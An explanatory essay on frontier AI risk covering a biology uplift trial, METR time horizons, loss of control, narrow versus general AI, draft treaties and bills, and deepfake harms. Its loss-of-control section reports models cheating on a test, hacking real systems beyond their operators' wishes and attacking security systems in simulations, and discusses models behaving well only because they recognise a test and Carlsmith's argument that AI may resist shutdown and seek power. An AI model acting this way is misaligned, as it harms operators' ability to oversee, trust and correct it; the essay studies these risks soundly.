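In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent the workflow for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

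The language models may still have helped with parts of the work. The group that used them had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without one, though even this difference could be due to chance. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that using a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

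This trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most novices into competent virologists within weeks. It does little to show that chatbots add no risk, because only nine people finished and the researchers could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. A doubling would matter if many people tried. The models tested are also more than a year old. The trial also provides little evidence about specialised biology models, or about whether current models help trained biologists, who are already closer to being able to make a weapon.

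Companies have acted without waiting for proof. Anthropic began releasing models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI described stronger safeguards the following month as its models approached the High threshold. But filters can fail. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its filters had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

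Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, although the rating is still no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models had not become more capable, but the rating could still change because Anthropic rates the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds measure ability instead, so a model can rank high on OpenAI's scale and low on Anthropic's.

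### Automated AI research

Automated research is on the lists because it could leave less time to prepare for other dangers. OpenAI released its first Critical model for cybersecurity about seven months after its first High one. If AI had doubled the pace of research, the company would have had about three and a half months to develop the safeguards that Astra needed. Faster research could also speed up work on safety, but some precautions, such as new laws, depend on people and institutions that would not speed up to match.

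The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of ten hours means a model completes about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. The model may finish in minutes, or use far more computation than anyone would pay for.

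In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers METR could check. The paper estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by about ten in a year.

Two statistical checks support the trend more than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks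 and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady line on METR's chart need not represent steady progress in ability.

A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. Developers can train a model intensively on problems that a computer can mark, such as making a program run faster, but there is no such marking scheme for choosing a promising research question. METR therefore asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models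 a year earlier.

Companies' own records show how agents perform on real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by length:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
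|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users. These are large gains in seven months, but the rates also suggest that the agents reach 50% success on tasks of roughly two or three hours, well short of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same comparison at 80% success. Its figures imply that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores for the same models would predict tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

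Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, but the 80% comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Some real assignments are vague or turn out to be impossible, and if more than a fifth are like that, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder ones as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents became more useful. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, so the company presumably finds the agents useful.

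These success rates don't measure how much faster AI as a whole is advancing. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and running experiments and deciding what to try next take the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) acknowledged such bottlenecks. It announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but said that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

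Google DeepMind's experience fits this explanation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, performed above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and investment. The company's position may be changing. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

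Anthropic reports more acceleration. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR examined the company's internal evidence in October and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

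AI has therefore met some of the thresholds for this capability. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as High for self-improvement. Even the doubling at Anthropic would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The companies' disagreement is a reason to measure the speed of research itself, as well as the length of tasks that agents can finish.

### Loss of control

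To escape its operators' control, a system needs to combine long-range planning, awareness of its situation and the ability to operate unaided. Airline scheduling software plans thousands of steps ahead but has no information about the engineers who could switch it off. A chatbot may accurately describe how its developer trains and tests it, but if it only answers questions, it can do little with that knowledge. A computer worm copies itself between machines without help but can't invent a new approach when defenders block it. A system with all three abilities could recognise that its operators were about to stop it, work out how to prevent that, and keep adapting as they responded.

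Testing these abilities separately can therefore understate the danger. Better planning adds little danger when a person must approve every action, but it may add a great deal when the system already runs for days alone. To do serious harm, a model with these abilities also needs enough access and some tendency to act against its operators' intentions, which researchers call misalignment.

The Hugging Face incident involved most of this combination on a small scale. The models pursued a goal through many steps without human help, guessed where the answers to their own test might be, and went beyond what their operators wanted. But OpenAI's account describes models trying to cheat on a test and does not mention attempts to avoid shutdown or gain lasting power. The incident shows that a narrow goal can lead a capable model to do real damage, but not that the model could have kept going once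 people tried to stop it.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Similar failures at three developers suggest that the cause is broader than one company's mistake.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby, so a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, even though it is the better hacker. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's decision to block an action. These results suggest that training can make a model more capable of harm and better behaved at the same time.

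The main doubt is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, which is one of the abilities that make loss of control possible. OpenAI built the new test around a widely reported failure, and a model as capable as Astra might notice the resemblance. Zero is still much better than 56%, but such a result becomes less reassuring as models get better at understanding their situation.

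Anthropic's Risk Report covers this danger under "misalignment in high-stakes settings". In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The report also disclosed Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, then the company's best model. Keeping a model private protects the public from people who might misuse it, but does less about misalignment because the model can still act inside the company.

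"Low" is a judgement about current models as Anthropic uses them, so it depends on how well the company knows its own safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, but notes that readers must assume it has not left out the worst. Anthropic could also be honest but mistaken about its safeguards. It took eleven months to discover that its biological filters were not running on millions of chats, and a model trying to avoid detection would be harder to notice than a switched-off filter.

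## Is a narrow AI safer than a general one?

If a system needs planning, awareness of its situation and freedom to act before it can escape its operators' control, developers could prevent this by building systems that lack at least one of the three. Several researchers have proposed versions of this, and lawmakers have begun to write rules that separate narrow systems from general ones. The researchers disagree about which of the three to leave out and whether systems would continue to lack it.

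### Why planning and awareness matter

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts a melted reactor with an AI that has a goal. The reactor can poison a region, but the contamination has no goal and does nothing to avoid the people cleaning it up. If an AI with a goal can work out that people might switch it off, it has a reason to prevent that, because it can achieve almost no goal once it is off. Money, computing power and spare copies of itself would also help with nearly any goal, so Carlsmith worries that capable systems may seek power even though nobody asked them to. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing position allows, and it will not resist when people correct it.

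Carlsmith thinks this worry applies to systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world covers what would happen if it gained or lost power over people. Such a system could work out what would follow if it had more computing power, or if it tried to prevent a shutdown, about as well as a person could.

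AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, has the second property, planning, but not the third, strategic awareness. It plans many moves ahead, but its model of the world covers only the game. Carlsmith tentatively puts self-driving cars in the same group. A chatbot's knowledge of people counts as strategic awareness only if the chatbot uses it to plan its own actions.

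The full argument has six steps, and Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
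| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements, and Carlsmith calls them highly unstable, but they can be used to see where narrow AI could help. If people could get most of what they want from systems without planning or awareness, they would have less incentive to build systems with those capabilities, which is the second step. Lowering the probability of that step from 80% to 20% would cut the original 5% to about 1.3%.

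Generality is not one of Carlsmith's three properties. A system that could only hack computers and copy itself might still be very dangerous if it planned and understood its situation. Generality matters indirectly, because strategic awareness requires knowledge of people, computers and institutions that few narrow tasks provide.

### Which ingredient to leave out

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* takes "AGI" to mean "autonomous general intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence". Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would apply the strictest rules to them. A chess program has only high intelligence. A driverless taxi is also autonomous but still narrow, while a chatbot that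 just answers questions is general and skilled but has little autonomy.

The taxi lacks generality and the chatbot lacks agency, but agency is much easier to add. A programmer can turn a chatbot into a simple agent in an afternoon, while giving a driving program knowledge of law, chemistry and human psychology would take far more work. Generality is therefore the better one to leave out if developers want to be confident that nobody will add it later.

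In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge but no agency. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so if a user asked whether a drug damages the liver, the system would give a probability based on all the theories that fit the evidence. It would have no goals of its own that a particular answer could advance. Bengio also wants to use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

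This design could preserve many of the benefits of general AI, but its safety depends on how people use its answers. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's planning with four separate systems. One predicts earnings, another suggests plans to raise them, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four pursues profit by itself, but together they do. Similarly, someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and have another program carry out each answer. The combined system would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself had no goals. Bengio's guardrail could block harmful actions, but only if the agent's builder chose to install it or was required to.

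### MIRI's medical AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, has considered leaving knowledge out of an AI. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* is about an imaginary international centre that has a monopoly on advanced AI research, no deadline and a duty to stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI advises such a centre to shut down, but also describes what it would try if it were forced to run one.

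MIRI regards everything an AI has to know, and every new level of skill it has to reach, as a burden on safety. The burdens differ in weight, so a careful developer would estimate each one and avoid the heaviest. MIRI guesses that these subjects would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would:

- computer programming, computer science and AI research;
- human psychology and the prediction of individual people;
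- game theory, which a system could use to reason about conflicts;
- decision theory, which it could use to reason about its own goals and their long-term consequences.

The first group could help a system improve itself or build a successor, and the second could help it anticipate or manipulate its operators. Large language models learn about all four because their developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. Some companies also deliberately train them to program and to do AI research.

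The medical project would avoid this by using two AIs. A weak one would read medical papers, extract the facts and write them in a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts alone. They could not train it on the papers, because papers mention the outside world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. A clinical trial report, for example, might explain that patients dropped out because they distrusted the hospital. The developers would gradually make the second AI more capable and stop at the first warning sign. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model, already showed this kind of sign in 2024. MIRI thinks the second AI might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before developers had to stop.

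MIRI would still prefer that nobody try. It thinks most ways of running the project would kill everyone if they produced a powerful AI, and says it would trust no more than about ten people to run it. It also tells governments not to rely on its advice about whom to put in charge. Another of its objections is to how developers usually respond to warning signs. They often do not know why a model misbehaves, so they try one fix after another until the behaviour disappears, even though the last fix may have hidden the behaviour without removing its cause.

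The objection about hidden warning signs is the most useful part of the case because it doesn't depend on MIRI's opinion of other researchers. If a medical AI stopped showing signs of planning, it might have stopped planning, or its developers might have selected a version whose planning they couldn't see. MIRI's list of heavy burdens has less support because nobody has measured them. Researchers could test part of it by training two models the same way, except that one gets no material on psychology or programming, and comparing how well each predicts what its overseers will do.

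Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a shorter version of the proposal in TIME magazine in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with one possible exception for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train these AIs on text from the internet or make them capable enough to start talking or planning. MIRI's note is stricter about data because it would also rule out ordinary biology papers. Yudkowsky would have dropped the exception at once if it made the ban more complicated politically, while MIRI gave up the idea because it doubts that more than a very few people could run the project safely.

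### Would people turn the tools into agents?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has long argued that AI tools will become agents because people want agents. In a 2018 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen points out that people would rather be driven somewhere than get good directions from a map, and investors would rather have the profit than advice on which share to buy. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is also slower than an agent, so in a market where seconds matter, its advice may be worthless by the time anyone reads it.

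Agency may help a system think better as well as act faster. A system answering a hard question could benefit from planning which information to gather and which line of reasoning to pursue. If so, even a system that only answers questions might do some planning, because developers would keep the versions that gave the best answers.

Branwen's prediction has held up well for general-purpose models. Developers first sold them mainly as chatbots, then gave them tools, memory and permission to act. OpenAI now measures its progress partly by how many hours of research its agents can do alone. Branwen acknowledges that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

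The objection is weaker for narrow systems. Suppose a laboratory connects a protein model to a robot, and the model chooses each experiment based on the last result. The model is now an agent, but it still lacks strategic awareness because it has no information about the people who run the laboratory. The danger increases if the laboratory puts a general-purpose model in charge of the protein model and the robot, because the whole system then has broad knowledge as well as agency. This is a tempting way to automate a laboratory, since the general-purpose model can also read papers, order supplies and write up the results.

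Specialised systems also have commercial advantages. Carlsmith notes that economies rely heavily on specialists, and that a phone's built-in torch and camera are worse than the best separate ones. But most people carry the phone because one flexible device is more convenient than several better ones. Customers may choose general AI for the same reason, unless laws or prices discourage it.

### Narrow tools in human hands

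The argument so far concerns an AI that acts against its operators. Narrowness offers much less protection against misuse, because a malicious person can supply the planning and awareness that the AI lacks. For example, a model that could design a more contagious virus would not need information about governments if the person using it already had that knowledge.

For misuse, MIRI's ranking of subjects may even be reversed. Medicine and biology are among the lighter burdens if the fear is that a system will outwit its operators, but among the heaviest if the fear is a biological weapon. Decision theory, one of MIRI's heavy subjects, would be of little use to a terrorist. US officials considered narrow biology models dangerous enough that a former rule set a much lower computing threshold for them than for other models.

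*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) defends the emphasis on loss of control. The paper accepts that people could use AI for engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks or oppression, but argues that humanity would probably survive these and might never recover from AI systems that took power for themselves. This is a good reason to treat loss of control as the larger existential risk. Narrow tools are still not safe, because they could contribute to a catastrophe that humanity survives.

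Access to a narrow AI is easier to control. Few people need a tool for designing viruses, so its owner could check each user's identity and purpose without inconveniencing many people. A general-purpose chatbot serves students, doctors and programmers, so its developer must pick out dangerous requests from an enormous number of ordinary ones. A narrow tool may also require expertise to use, whereas a chatbot can explain the tool's output to a beginner. Both advantages disappear if the owner publishes the tool for anyone to download and a general-purpose model can operate it.

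### Can a skill stay narrow?

A narrow AI may stop being narrow as its developer keeps improving it. MIRI expects this to happen eventually in medicine. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," it writes, and a system good enough at explaining them would begin to infer what that world was like. Leaving out programming would not help forever, since humans invented programming without being taught. The two-AI project is therefore a way to make more medical progress before the danger arrives, and MIRI does not claim that it would work at every level of ability.

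Carlsmith adds a reason to expect general systems. Some valuable tasks, such as designing a good railway system or running a company, lack millions of examples to learn from, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train a system broadly and then adapt it. General-purpose models are also moving into specialised fields, and OpenAI's have begun designing proteins.

The history of AI gives some reason for doubt, however. Carlsmith observes that people have often wrongly claimed that an AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. AlphaGo surpassed the best human players without any general understanding of people. When Carlsmith wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have little broad understanding of what was happening on the street, though driving had seemed to require it.

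Whether a skill stays narrow probably depends on how much of the world affects the answer. The rules of Go describe everything that matters in the game, so a system can improve almost indefinitely without learning about anything else. How tightly a molecule binds to a protein depends on physics and chemistry. The result of a clinical trial also depends on whether patients take their pills, whether doctors report side effects and whether a company hides bad results, so a system that predicted trials would gain from learning about people. A developer who wanted a narrow medical system could choose the molecular problems and leave the trials to humans, giving up some usefulness for safety.

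### Is "general" a scientific category?

*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. If there is no scientific difference between general and narrow AI, a law that treats them differently may regulate the wrong things.

Carlsmith finds that people use "AGI" or "human-level AI" to mean a single system as intelligent as a person, one that can do anything a person can, machines that together do every job more cheaply than workers, or a system that learns as humans do. It is often unclear whether "a person" means an average person or the best one. Carlsmith also objects that the contrast between AGI and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. A system that could learn any profession in a week but had so far learned only accounting would be narrow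 in what it can perform but extremely general in what it can learn. A bundle of a thousand specialised programs would be general in performance but narrow in learning ability.

The distinction between narrow and general AI is imprecise but can still be useful. Doctors have no exact point at which a person becomes old, but age helps them judge the risks of an operation. AlphaGo and GPT-6 differ greatly in the range of things they can do, even if nobody can say exactly where generality begins. Carlsmith's argument avoids the word "generality" and depends on planning, awareness and the ability to gain power. Those concepts are also imprecise, and Carlsmith considers muddled concepts of agency one of the most likely ways for the whole argument to mislead.

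The objection is stronger against laws than against the theory, because a court has to decide whether a particular model is legal, while a researcher can work with a loose description such as "fairly general".

### Where rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give developers a first test, which treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or can turn a written description into images or video.

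The test is only indicative, and a model's breadth can outweigh the result. The Commission gives examples of models that would not count as general even though they were trained with ten times as much computation as the test requires, including one that only transcribes speech, one that plays chess and one that models the weather. The transcription model passes the test because it also produces text, but it can do too little with that text to count as general.

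This is a sensible way to handle a blurred category, because the number is enough to settle most cases easily and only the exceptions need judgement. But the duties depend on how broad a model is, so a biology model that could help design a weapon might escape them because it is narrow. The guidelines therefore suit the risks of general-purpose models better than they suit the misuse of specialised tools.

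Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and that would mainly limit computation. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Computation used in training | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and an international body may monitor it |
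| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned unless the body grants an exemption |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned unless the body grants an exemption |

Under the treaty, developers could own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, without placing them in a monitored building. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. At full speed, 16 chips perform about 10^22 operations in a week, so a secret training run on them would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations.

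The limits would also need to change as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so after one more year at that rate a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It would permit and encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and robots for specific tasks, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

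Narrow systems could also be exempted from the training limits. The draft treaty mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and lets the head of the international body add other activities that seem safe. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. A medical model might therefore be trained with more than 10^24 FLOP under supervision. This is more permissive than MIRI's note suggests, but the note is about medical AIs at least as capable as humans, and the exemptions may be meant for much weaker systems.

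The treaty reverses the EU's burden of proof. A large chess or weather model falls outside the EU's general-purpose rules because it is narrow, but under the treaty it would need permission if it crossed a limit. The treaty's approach is safer if a supposedly narrow system turns out to be general, but it could delay harmless work. The treaty also leaves small models unrestricted whatever their subject, so a dangerous biology model could fall outside it by using little computation.

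### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The definition of superintelligence in their summary relies on ability and does not mention computation. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include two kinds of system:

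- one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so;
- one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first part requires generality, so it would not cover a superhuman chess program. The second does not, and it resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, which covers any AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The words "easily be modified" address Branwen's problem, since a developer could not avoid the ban by selling a dangerous system without the last few lines of code that would make it an agent.

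Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives this objection some support. It lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the Act would ban, and it cites the recent hacking by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as cases of AI escaping human control. A prosecutor could combine these passages to argue that some existing models were illegal under the Act.

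The phrase "match or exceed" causes a similar problem because the summary does not specify which people to compare a system with or how many tasks count. Current general-purpose models do better than most people on many exams but still fail at much of the work that professionals do. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, without mentioning systems that only match it. That version would cover fewer of today's models, but it also leaves open which humans to compare them with.

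The sponsors could reply that they meant to cover some current AI because they believe companies have already lost control of it. Under their summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers could repair some models instead of destroying them. But violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, so developers need to know before training a model whether it will be legal. The sponsors could make the definition clearer by naming the tests a model must not pass and the group of people who set the human standard.

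In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supports a federal AI agency but opposes the bill for going too far. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country. The bill's sponsors do want international agreements, but the American ban would take effect without them. A permanent ban makes the definition of superintelligence matter even more, because Congress would be setting a lasting definition for a technology whose abilities change every few months. A pause could use a rougher definition, which the new agency could revise as evidence arrived.

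## Do image and video generators contribute to catastrophic risk?

An image generator is a narrow tool by most of the standards discussed above. It turns a written description or an existing picture into a new picture, and it makes no plans. Most generators use diffusion, in which developers add random noise to millions of pictures and train a neural network to remove it. To generate a picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description. Video generators process many frames together so that a face, for example, stays the same from one frame to the next.

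Generated videos can be very convincing. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers correctly labelled 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators as fake. They labelled only 24% of real clips as fake, so they did somewhat better than the paper suggests when it calls their performance barely above chance. For clips that LTX 2.3, a freely downloadable model, made from a frame of real video, the figure was 25.2%, almost the same as for real clips.

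People may do better with sound and more context. In *What I See is What I Hear*, a 2026 study of deepfakes and hearing ability, 31 hearing participants judged clips with 88.0% accuracy. The clips were different, though, so sound may not explain the whole gap.

Automatic detectors also struggled. Shykula and colleagues tested nine, and the best scored 69.7 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. After they retrained that detector on clips from one recent generator, it scored above 93 on three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on clips from other generators helped little or made it worse. Detectors can therefore catch up, but only if someone keeps retraining them on the right examples.

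### The harms so far

The largest documented case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that could post pictures on the social network X. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, and estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

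The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, studied a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images of people, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is scaled up from 101 images in the sample, so it could be about a fifth too high or too low by chance alone. Both estimates are based on what the images show, and the Center's includes people in swimwear, so neither is an exact count of images made without consent.

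X restricted the feature in January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that in November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI. The states allege that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users and that Grok can still make such images.

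Fraudsters use synthetic video to impersonate people. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

Political campaigns have also adopted the technology. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the 2026 US midterm campaigns up to 11 October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on the AI ads the group detected in 2024. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a later count by the journalism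 organisation Poynter, which put the spending at $187 million.

These totals include ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, so they don't measure deception. Other ads fabricated speech by real people. One for Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed a fabricated version of the Democrat James Talarico delivering a monologue on God and gender. The true number of AI ads is probably higher than the count. The Wesleyan Media Project's September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), explains that the group often cannot tell whether an ad used AI, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer.

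It is unclear how well such ads work. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) cites strategists who think the ads are effective, while FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that they may backfire. In Axios's *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), some operatives say that most voters can now recognise the fakes and may punish a campaign for dishonesty. The experiment by Shykula and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that most voters can recognise them.

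### Why these harms fall short of catastrophe

An AI-generated sexual image can do lasting damage to the person it depicts, and millions of such images are a very large social harm. But the damage falls on many people separately and does not spread from one victim to the next as a disease does. Even the Arup fraud, a spectacular case, cost about $25 million, a fortieth of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

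Authorities can also act against these harms while they are happening. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request or face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission has sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell tools for undressing people in photographs.

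The European Union has gone further by regulating the generators themselves. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the EU's new ban covers systems built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them. The ban is due to apply from December 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

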